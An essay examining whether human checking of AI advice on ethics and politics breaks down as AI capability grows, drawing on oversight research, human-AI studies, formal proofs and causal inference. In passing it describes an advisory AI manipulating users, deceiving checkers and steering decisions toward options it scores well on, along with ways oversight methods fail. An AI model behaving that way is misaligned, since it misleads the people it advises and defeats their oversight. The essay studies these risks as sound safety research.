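# Does the difficulty of checking AI advice on ethics and politics depend on how capable the AI is?

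## Checking AI advice, and the idea of a capability threshold

Checking AI advice means finding out whether a recommendation from an AI system is right without taking the system's word for it. Some researchers who worry about AI systems that act on their own would rather build systems that only advise, and rely on people to catch bad advice. A common objection is that people can no longer tell good advice from bad once AI systems know and understand sufficiently more than they do. Ethical and political advice doesn't fit neatly into this debate, because people already struggle to check one another's advice on questions such as whether to close a hospital or raise a tax. This is partly because they disagree about what matters and partly because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

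### Advisers that leave the decision to people

One version of the proposal is Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which offers draft wording for the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. The system should be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It may disagree with the user, and should do so openly, but the user makes the choice. In one example, a legislative aide asks which two or three health bills a senator should push, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and that will be popular in her state. Ideally, the AI answers that question and then separately mentions a pandemic-preparedness bill that does poorly on both criteria but might matter enormously. The note is based on a couple of days' work and describes its conclusions as very tentative.

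Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want AI systems that do not pursue goals. Their "Scientist AI" would build theories to explain data and attach probabilities to its answers. A person or another AI could keep asking for the grounds of each argument, as peer reviewers do. *AI as IA* (2025) describes earlier work in moral philosophy, in which Savulescu and Maslen (2015) and Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) imagined a moral adviser that starts from the user's stated values and works out what they imply, using far more information than a human could process. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, favours advisers that are wise but not fully autonomous. He worries that developers' interests will influence the advice, that people will find it hard to tell truthful systems from those merely marketed as truthful, and that the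 people who are meant to decide could gradually lose power.

An AI that can only give advice can still affect what happens. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a question-answering system as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. Even if its only goal were to predict well, it would have an incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Bengio's group anticipates part of this problem and suggests that the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that an election forecast could not make itself come true. This precaution is sensible for forecasts but does less for advice, since the purpose of a recommendation is to change what somebody does.

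Much then depends on the person receiving the advice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong, and they include judgments about justice and fairness among its tasks. To intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. When AI advises and people decide, they have the control because they can always reject the advice. It is harder to ensure that they have the understanding. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

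The usual reply is that people can verify what the AI tells them. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, states the underlying principle, that evaluation is easier than generation, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. In his example, someone who might never have found a bug in a computer program can confirm it fairly easily once a second model has identified the faulty line and an input that triggers the failure. Aaron Scher, in *Note on something from the superalignment section*, accepts that judging a piece of AI safety research is very likely somewhat easier than producing it, but doubts that the difference is large enough to base a plan on.

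### Why checking might stop working

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability beyond which human checking stops working as a safeguard. The argument for one starts from the capability gap, the difference between what the AI knows or can work out and what the person checking it can. As the gap widens, the checker can assess less of the reasoning behind a recommendation. The signs people normally use to judge whether something is true also become less reliable. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, so the investigator would have much less reason to believe the same story.

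Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, make a related argument about AI systems that do safety research. They expect more capable systems to produce more complex work that is harder to evaluate, and they think some solutions may eventually rest on arguments that humans cannot follow at all. Growing complexity makes checking gradually harder, and only arguments that nobody can follow would create anything like a threshold.

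Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of making limited human oversight go far enough in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe a common framing in which a weak but trustworthy judge uses the strong system's own abilities to evaluate it, for instance by having two copies of it argue opposite sides. How far such methods can go is an open question. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of lay online workers could assess new research in string theory, even with the task cut into small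 pieces and AI systems debating in front of them. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using these protocols in production.

Carlsmith also sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them, and this ordering does not depend on AI. In some fields, people can check whether a clearly defined number goes up. In the sciences, they can test opinions against experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, his term for a category that includes philosophy and some forms of political debate, people mostly have to rely on thinking about the question, and he finds humanity's record of consensus and clear progress there much weaker. If he is right, moral and political advice is hard to check even when the AI is no more capable than the person checking it.

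The distinction Bowkis and colleagues draw between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks helps limit this claim. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Yet some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The lack of a formula therefore does not prove that advice on ethics cannot be checked.

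### What a check can consist of

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a health authority runs a small rural maternity unit and has no specialist stroke team. An AI system advises it to close the unit and spend the money on a stroke team. The change would gain an estimated 40 life-years a year (a life-year is one extra year of life for one person), but 400 families a year would have to travel for over an hour to reach a maternity ward. This advice is value-laden, meaning that its correctness depends partly on how much weight different goods, harms or rights receive.

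The authority's board could have its own analysts redo the work from the raw data without looking at the AI's answer. This is the most independent check, and it costs roughly as much as getting the advice without AI. It also requires analysts who can do the work themselves, so a wide capability gap between them and the AI affects this check first.

Testing the steps takes less work. The board can compare the 400 families with the birth register, look up the driving times, and check whether the evidence on stroke teams comes from regions like its own. Leike's bug is another example of this kind of checking. *Automation and Validation* (Cook, 2025) describes certificates, which are ways of verifying a calculation with far less effort than it took to find the solution. For example, anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it. Formal proof is a related method, but Cook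 describes it as extremely tedious and expensive to produce.

An outcome check judges the advice by what happened after the authority followed it. The board closes the unit, waits some years and counts the results. By then the midwives have left, so the check helps the next authority more than this one.

People can also judge an AI adviser by its track record. *Training AI to do alignment research* proposes a "parliament" of AI advisers to which developers would put questions such as whether to release a model. Instead of checking each answer, developers would hold back data from after 2020 and test whether the advisers make superhuman forecasts about that period and arrive at key research results from it. If the process reaches better conclusions than humans otherwise would, the paper proposes that developers defer to it. Deferring means adopting a view because the adviser holds it, without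 seeing the reasons for it. However, forecasts and discoveries have answers that someone can look up later. The health board could learn a good deal about the 40 life-years from a strong record on those, but it is much less clear what it could learn about how to weigh the life-years against the journeys.

Finally, the board can get a second opinion. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a set-up in which a separate language model reads the conversation between a person and a possibly misaligned AI system. After each turn, it either sends the person a private note or stays silent, but it cannot block anything. The aim is to narrow the capability gap by giving the person a capable helper. The person must still decide whether to believe the helper. Agreement between two AI systems may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because shared training data and methods can make their errors more correlated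 than those of human researchers, as the *Automated Alignment* paper notes.

When none of these procedures can show whether the advice is right, people often use a substitute check, such as testing whether the adviser is consistent or gives good reasons. This can expose a careless adviser, but a perfectly consistent adviser can still be wrong.

### The parts of a recommendation

Which of these checks will help depends on which part of the recommendation is in doubt. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, lists what a person needs in order to choose rationally: justified beliefs about the options, about the outcomes each can lead to, about how probable those outcomes are, and about how much value they yield. A compact version fits on one line. Let Y(a) stand for the outcomes to expect from option a, with the probabilities already taken into account, and Y(b) for those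 of option b. Let w stand for the weights that a given person attaches to each kind of outcome. Option a is better than option b for that person when

w · [Y(a) − Y(b)] > 0

The dot means: multiply each difference in outcomes by its weight, then add up the results.

In the maternity case, a is closing the unit and b is keeping it. Closing it gains 40 life-years but adds 400 long journeys. Give a life-year the weight 1, and let c be the badness of one family's long journey, measured in life-years. The advice to close is right if 40 − 400c is positive, so c must be below 0.1, or about five weeks of life. A board member who thinks a long journey is as bad as losing three weeks of life should therefore vote to close the unit, while one who puts it at two months should vote to keep it, even if they agree on the facts and neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

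That leaves three things to check.

- The factual estimates: how many families there are, how long the drive takes, how much good a stroke team does.
- The outcome of the option not taken, or counterfactual. Before the vote, Y(a) and Y(b) are both forecasts. Afterwards one of them turns into a record and the other never does. If the unit closes, the authority can count its stroke deaths, but it cannot count the deaths that would have occurred had the unit stayed open.
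- The weights, here the value of c.

How useful a factual check is depends on each member's weights, which the check does not test. Suppose the true gain is 20 life-years rather than 40. The break-even point drops from about five weeks to about two and a half, so the member who put the journey at three weeks should now change sides. The error makes no difference to the member who said two months, which is above both break-even points.

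*AI as IA* describes proposals in which the user supplies w and the machine does the rest, so the user only has to check that the machine applied the weights faithfully. But a health authority has no single set of stated values to supply. Its board members, the rural families and the stroke patients may all give different figures for c. If informed and reasonable people still disagree after hearing one another out, c is a contested value.

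The formula also compares only a with b, so it can't find an option c, such as a midwife-led unit with an ambulance on standby. This is one reason Forethought wants AI advisers to widen the set of options before ranking them. And the formula works only if everything at stake can go into one sum. Someone who thinks rural families have a right to a nearby ward, whatever the total, would object to using a sum at all before disputing any of the numbers.

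### Three meanings of "depends on capability"

The claim that checking depends on how capable the AI is could mean that capability affects whether a check exists at all, how much effort the check takes, or how much harm follows without one. The claim may be true of some of these and not others.

Whether a way to check advice exists can be independent of the adviser's capability. A map can be used to check a driving time whether the figure came from a clerk or a superintelligence. There may be no procedure that shows the right weight to give a family's journey, and in that case the clerk's advice can't be checked either. Villiger reaches a similar conclusion about individual choices. If the values of the options do not already allow a person to determine the rational choice, AI assistance does not change that, even on his generous assumption that the AI draws correct conclusions from whatever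 data exist. Capability does matter when an argument is too complex for any human to follow, because a check that worked on simpler advice would disappear as capability rose.

Checking advice can take more or less effort as AI systems become more capable. More capable systems can produce longer and stranger analyses, which take more effort to review, but they can also do some of the reviewing, as the warden is meant to. In practice, a check is useful only if it fits the time available. A board that meets for one afternoon gets nothing from a check that takes six months.

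Advice can do more harm without becoming harder to check. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and severity depends on who acts on the advice and whether they can undo it. Suppose a consultant with a spreadsheet uses an arguable figure for c and one district loses its maternity unit. If an AI system good enough to win the trust of every health authority in the country uses the same figure, small units close everywhere, though the figure is no harder to check. The additional harm comes directly from wide adoption, and capability matters because it encourages adoption.

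## Advice that is hard to check because the AI knows more

Some advice is hard to check only because the adviser knows more than the person receiving it. Someone with enough knowledge and time could find the answer, but the person who has to decide can't. People usually have this case in mind when they talk about a capability threshold, and here the difficulty does grow with the AI's ability. How much this impairs checking depends on what methods people have for working around the gap in knowledge.

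### How a capability gap defeats checking

Suppose a town council asks an AI system how to protect the town from floods, and the system writes a 900-page report recommending a barrier across the river. The councillors may not know enough hydrology to tell whether the report's flood model suits a river like theirs. Reading the report more carefully won't help, because spotting a mistake in the model would take knowledge they don't have.

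A long argument is hard to check even for a reviewer who has the background knowledge. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the reviewer judges each one correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of judging every step correctly is about 37%, assuming the errors are independent.

Omissions are even harder to check. Suppose the barrier would push floodwater into a village downstream and the report doesn't mention it. Every figure in the report could still be correct. If an engineer from the village raises the point, the council can have somebody look into it within a week. But nobody can confirm in the same way that the report leaves out nothing important, because a reviewer would have to search through everything it might have included. The more the adviser knows that the reviewer doesn't, the more possible omissions the reviewer will never think of.

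Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation has a limit. A person can confirm a bug that a second model points out in a program, but has nothing to confirm if the model reports that the program is fine.

A clean report from a critic is still worth something, and how much depends on how often the critic finds omissions that are there. Suppose that 30% of such reports leave out something serious. Let d be the probability that the critic finds the omission when there is one, and assume that the critic never raises a false alarm. After the critic has found nothing, the probability that the report is still missing something serious is

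0.3(1 − d) / [0.3(1 − d) + 0.7]

If d is 0.8, this comes to about 8%. If d is 0.2, it comes to about 26%, hardly better than before. The councillors see the same clean report either way. To learn d, they would have to test the critic on reports whose omissions they already know. Carlsmith suggests a similar experiment for philosophy, in which researchers would write subtly bad arguments, find people who can't detect the mistakes, and see whether they can with AI assistance. One weakness is that humans devise the planted mistakes, so a critic could do well on them and still miss others.

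### What happened when people checked an AI that usually knew better

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone, which suggested that people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. But when Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6 on average), and those who sent none did best. People may have answered on their own when they already knew and taken the model's word when they didn't.

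An invented example shows why that strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and would have to guess between two options on the rest, while a model gets 75% right on any set of questions. Alone, the person would score about 60 and the model 75. If the person answers the 20 and copies the model on the other 80, they score 80 without checking any of the model's answers. With a model that gets 99% right, the same strategy scores 99.2, almost no better than the model alone, because the model already gets nearly all of the person's 20 questions right.

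The pattern didn't appear in a second set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Recchia's group thinks the strategy would have been useless there, since the participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

The group then ran two experiments with questions that most people couldn't answer unaided, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's initial answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. In an unplanned analysis, these participants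 did better on the questions the model got wrong. But they also moved less towards its answers in general, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

Cross-examining the model sometimes helped participants reach the right answer. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways.

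The main experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. In it, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. The researchers told them that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 75% were correct. Half the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer.

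The research questions made no significant difference on any of the three preregistered measures. Recchia and colleagues report average accuracy of 73% with the research questions and 74% without them. The group with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse in the first of two waves of participants, and there was no difference in the second. Each person did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and scored roughly what they would have scored by accepting every answer unread.

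Research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many participants treated the failure to find a contradiction as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. This is an example of the omission problem, because the participant had searched without finding the flaw and couldn't tell how likely the search had been to find it. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed the research questions for the twelve items that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

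The study tested only laypeople, on two-choice questions, with simple forms of help and models from 2023. It was designed to detect a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. It is still useful evidence about the capability gap separate from disagreements about values, because people struggled even though the questions had answers that experts had verified.

An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is consistent with this. The combination tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

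### Ways around the gap

The council could break the report into pieces. A hydrologist checks the flood model, an accountant checks the costs, and nobody has to understand all 900 pages. This deals with the report's length and, if the right specialists exist, with the council's lack of background. It does little to catch omissions, because none of the pieces mentions the village downstream.

A second AI system could help there, especially if its task is to argue against the first. In a debate between two AI systems, each side gains by pointing out what the other left out, which gives the human judge a specific claim to examine. In studies that Recchia and colleagues review, debate did better than a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. As the single adviser became stronger, judges agreed with it more often and their accuracy fell, which is close to what the threshold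 argument predicts. However, a real adviser would normally argue for the answer it considers best and would usually be right, so it is much harder to do better than simply deferring to it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a scalable oversight method, such as debate, beat that kind of adviser.

People can also test an adviser without following its reasoning. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He called a statement esoteric if a novice can't judge whether it is true and exoteric if a novice can. An esoteric statement can later become exoteric. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse over a certain town on a certain date, most people can't judge the prediction, but on that date anyone in the town can see whether it was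 right. After enough correct predictions, a person who knows no astronomy has good reason to trust the astronomer about the next one.

Goldman's test doesn't depend on the size of the gap. An AI system could be far better at hydrology than any human, and the councillors could still compare its forecasts of river levels with the marks on the bridge. The test does require predictions that come due before the council has to decide, and enough of them to rule out luck. It also covers only the kind of question on which the adviser has a record. (Whether anything similar could show that an adviser is good at ethics is a separate problem.)

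### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that people can check work they could not have produced and may not understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

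For the others, readers have to rely on mathematicians to work through the text. When OpenAI released a much smaller set of proofs in February, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". In October, it warned that some of the results without Lean versions could contain issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others.

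Human experts have since independently worked through the model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Quanta presents this as an exception among recent AI proofs.

In a more extreme case in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper to read. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library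 of formalised mathematics certified the result within about a day, after running several independent checking programs. Understanding how the proof works will take much longer, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months on it.

The gap between the AI and its checkers was very large here, but the check took a day. This was possible because a checking program such as Lean applies fixed rules to each step, whatever the reason for taking it. The length of a proof is therefore no obstacle, and Lean rejects any proof that skips a necessary step. People still have to read the statement being proved for themselves, but in this case it is short.

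Reading the statement matters because Lean checks only what somebody has written in Lean. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who read the paper and relied on the Lean check would have trusted an argument that Lean had never checked.

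The same limit would apply to the flood barrier. An AI system could prove that its design is the cheapest one that meets a list of requirements, and a computer could confirm the proof. But if the list didn't include protecting the village downstream, the barrier could flood the village even though the proof was valid.

### When neither experiments nor proofs help

People have neither of these tools for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. He defines the category by how people can evaluate the work, not by the skills used to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. The category includes futurism, even though its questions have factual answers, because people need those answers before they can check them.

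Although he doubts the human record in these fields, he thinks there has been progress in philosophy, politics and ethics, and that careful thought provides some evidence. But disagreement is far more widespread and persistent in these fields than in the natural sciences. He is also asking about AI systems roughly as good as the best human experts, so a wider capability gap would add to the difficulty he describes.

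One objection is that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. Two experiments might give figures of 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds for how long a chemical takes to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases it. Repeating them would only reproduce the disagreement. Somebody has to realise that one experiment is measuring something else, such as how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. Carlsmith's definition still counts this as ordinary science, because biologists can design an experiment to test the explanation once somebody suggests it.

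That answer works for insights that somebody has put forward, but less well for ones nobody has mentioned. A biologist can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper confuses two quantities, but if the reviewer says the paper looks fine, the biologist is in the same position as the councillors with their clean report. Omissions therefore remain a problem even in fields with excellent experiments, though experiments at least give scientists a chance of coming across something their theory left out.

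The category may not be needed, since what matters is how hard a piece of work is to check. Carlsmith's own examples suggest a continuous range. He finds economics and neuroscience harder to evaluate because economists often can't run controlled experiments and neuroscientists have limited access to the brain. Philosophy isn't all at the hardest end of that range either, since analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a good argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the conclusion. The category is still useful for explaining why some work is hard to check, and it suggests what might help, since a political claim becomes easier to evaluate if somebody can derive a prediction from it.

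The disagreement about philosophy goes back to Leike's principle that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", particularly with assistance. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes this claim and replies that evaluating alignment research is difficult at present. For philosophy, the principle itself is open to doubt. A false claim about an algorithm or a dataset tends to fail when somebody runs the algorithm or looks at the data, but a political manifesto can be persuasive, wrong and very hard to refute. Writing one might be easier for an AI system than finding the error would be for its readers.

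Even if safety depends on settling only a few philosophical questions, those few may matter a great deal, and people can't always choose when to face them. If AI systems or their supporters argue persuasively that AI systems deserve legal rights, governments will have to respond whether or not anyone can evaluate the argument well. The worst outcome would be a method for evaluating philosophy that seemed to work but didn't, because people would then accept persuasive mistakes with more confidence than before.

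People could perhaps avoid evaluating the hard answers directly by training a system on questions they can check and relying on its honesty to carry over to the harder ones. Another approach uses no human answers and looks for judgments inside the model that are consistent with one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on deliberately difficult datasets. One contained public statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the researchers asked for accuracy, most methods picked up political leaning instead, because it was the more prominent feature inside the model.

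Another dataset mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. An ideal method would have scored the solutions as clearly true or clearly false, and the political claims about halfway between. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried performed reliably across their tests, and combining methods helped only partly. The models tested were fairly small, dated from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so newer systems may do better. But the researchers could see these failures only because they already knew which statements were accurate and which were matters of opinion.

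## Advice that rests on what would have happened otherwise

Some advice is hard to check even for a person who knows everything the adviser knows, because judging it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the health authority closes its maternity unit, as the AI advised, and over the next year the region loses 960 life-years to strokes. The AI estimates that the region would have lost 1,000 if the unit had stayed open, which would mean the advice saved the promised 40. The board can count the life-years that were lost, but it can't check the AI's estimate that way because the unit did close.

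The board can't avoid the problem by judging the 960 on its own, because advice to choose one option over another is a claim about how their outcomes differ. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) contrasts two historians' views of such claims. E. H. Carr dismissed what-if questions as a parlour game. Robert Fogel held that anyone who says one event caused another has already assumed something about what would have happened without the first. If Fogel is right, the board can't say the closure saved anyone without relying on a figure like the AI's 1,000.

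### The fundamental problem of causal inference

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its name and a precise form, using a model he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, which could be a patient, a school or a region, and two options, a and b. The unit has two potential outcomes: Y(u, a) is what would happen under a, and Y(u, b) is what would happen under b. The effect on that unit of choosing a over b is

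Y(u, a) − Y(u, b)

The unit can receive only one of the options, so nobody can observe both outcomes, which means nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistics textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient called Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment. She would have died after one year with a new operation, but her doctors cannot find that out.

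People often feel that they do observe effects. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure that the switch did it. Holland replies that this person is assuming the room would otherwise have stayed dark, as it was a moment earlier. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the same person would be much less sure.

One of Holland's two general solutions is to assume that a unit behaves the same way at different times. A scientist who has studied a piece of equipment carefully can try b, then a, and treat the difference as the effect. The scientist also has to assume that trying b didn't change how the equipment responds to a. Careful work can make such assumptions convincing, but nobody can be certain of them. They are much more plausible for a light switch than for a health service. The board could compare the 960 with last year's figure, but last winter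 may have been milder, and the population is now a year older. The board also can't go back to the old arrangement to check, because the midwives have left.

Holland's other solution is to estimate the average effect over many regions, because nobody can observe the effect in any one of them. If some regions close their units and others keep them, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes can serve as the estimate. This also requires the assumption that the two groups were otherwise alike. That is much easier to believe if a coin toss decided which regions closed their units.

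### When there are enough similar cases

One region's figures are almost no evidence of the closure's effect. Suppose that yearly losses vary with a standard deviation of 60 for reasons unrelated to the maternity unit. If the closure had made no difference and the region still lost 1,000 life-years in an average year, it would lose 960 or fewer in about one year in four.

A trial could do better by tossing a coin for each region. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 40, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the number of regions needed in each group is

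n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² / 40² ≈ 35.3

which rounds up to 36. (The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.) The whole trial therefore needs 72 similar regions, all willing to let a coin decide whether they keep their maternity units.

Even this trial might not settle the vote. If the measured gain were exactly 40 life-years, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 68. The board member who thinks a long journey is as bad as losing three weeks of life would support closure only for a gain of more than 23, which is well inside the interval. Telling a gain of 40 from a gain of 20 would take about 142 regions in each group, because halving the difference quadruples the number of regions needed. The result would also be an average, so a region with unusually bad roads could still lose by closing its unit.

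When there are many cases, though, people can check advice without knowing what would have happened in any particular one. At Tetlock's talk, the discussion turned to the Air France jet that crashed in the Atlantic after ice blocked its air-pressure probes. Tetlock pointed out that investigators explain crashes extremely well but can't predict the next one. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, answered that they can predict that planes with better probes will crash less often. Airlines fly enough planes to test that prediction.

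### Answers that arrive decades later, or never

Sometimes a comparison group exists but its results take a generation to arrive. Suppose an AI system advises a government to offer free nursery places to two-year-olds, saying the children will earn more at 30. The government could hand out the places by lottery to get a fair comparison, but it would wait 28 years for the answer. By then nobody would be using that AI system, and the result would be weak evidence about whichever system had replaced it.

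Long delays also make the original forecast less trustworthy. In the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run, the best forecasters ("superforecasters") were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. In his earlier studies, which asked about events up to five years away, hardly anyone did much better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. An AI system might forecast accurately further ahead, but a record of 28-year forecasts takes 28 years to build unless developers withhold recent data from the system and test it on past events. Those tests can only check forecasts for options that somebody chose, because the results of the other options were never observed.

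The health authority could also wait and compare years instead of regions. The same formula would then require 36 years of results before the closure and 36 after it. Stroke treatment would change so much over those 72 years that the comparison would mostly measure progress in medicine.

Waiting doesn't help at all when there is nothing to compare the outcome with. Suppose a country is writing a constitution, and an AI system recommends a parliamentary system over a presidential one on the grounds that it would make a coup less likely. The country takes the advice and has no coup for thirty years. Other countries have chosen presidential systems, but they didn't choose at random, and they differ in wealth, history and how much power their armies already had. With each further year, people learn more about how the country fares under a parliamentary system, but not about how it would have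 fared under a presidential one.

*Tetlock and Counter-factual History* argues that specific evidence can make some what-ifs about a single historical case quite probable. It says that if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers would probably not have overthrown the Kerensky government by force, since coups like that are very rare and no other party seems to have seriously considered one. The argument is plausible because it covers a few months and one unusual event. The paper concedes that, over a few more decades, some other disaster might have ruined Russia anyway. A constitution is meant to last for generations, so the evidence about what the alternative would have led to is much weaker.

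### Why scoring the forecasts isn't enough

People could score the adviser's forecasts over many decisions instead of arguing about each one. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market that works this way. A prediction market pays people for accurate forecasts. Hanson's decision market runs one for each option, and the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast. Nobody can score the forecasts about the rejected options, so the market cancels those bets.

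Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how this can reward dishonesty. A manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time, and the market currently puts A at 60% and B at 80%. One expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires B, and her correction to A's figure earns nothing because A never does the job. If she raises A's figure to 70% but also pushes B's below 70%, the manager hires A, the developer she thinks is less likely to finish on time, and she gets paid for improving A's forecast.

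Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first described this problem formally. They proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best policy for every participant in such a market. With a single expert, however, a suitable rule can reward the expert for honestly naming the best option. Such a rule would give a board's sole AI adviser a reason to be honest, though the board still couldn't find out whether the adviser's forecast for the rejected option was right. If developers trained an AI system to maximise a badly designed score, the training could favour steering decisions towards options on which the system scores well, even if nobody intended that.

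As a remedy, Chen's group proposes choosing at random some of the time. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with a probability of 90% and the other developer with a probability of 10%, and divides each payment by the probability of the choice made. Under one standard scoring rule, an expert who changes a forecast expects to earn the square of the old forecast's distance from her belief minus the square of the new forecast's distance. Moving A from 60% to 70% is therefore worth 10², or 100 points. If she is honest about B, the manager hires A only one time in ten but pays ten times as much for the forecast on A, so she still expects 100 points. If she lies by pushing B down from 80% to 65%, A becomes the favourite and she again expects 100 points for A, but she also expects to lose 15², or 225 points, on B, for a net loss of 125 points.

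Chen and colleagues prove that experts in these markets have an incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. In the example, this means hiring the less promising developer one time in ten. The manager could cut that to one time in a thousand, but would then have to multiply the payments for that choice by a thousand, and the possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The proof also assumes that the experts care only about their scores. An AI adviser could still have a reason to lie if its maker would profit from one of the options.

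A health ministry might be willing to test an AI's advice on maternity units by following it in most regions and doing the opposite in a few chosen at random. This would keep the AI forecasting honestly and provide the comparison group a trial needs, but if the advice was right, families and patients in those few regions would be worse off. It is hard to imagine a country choosing its constitution this way, and even one that did would have only one constitution and one history, so it still wouldn't know how the alternative would have turned out.

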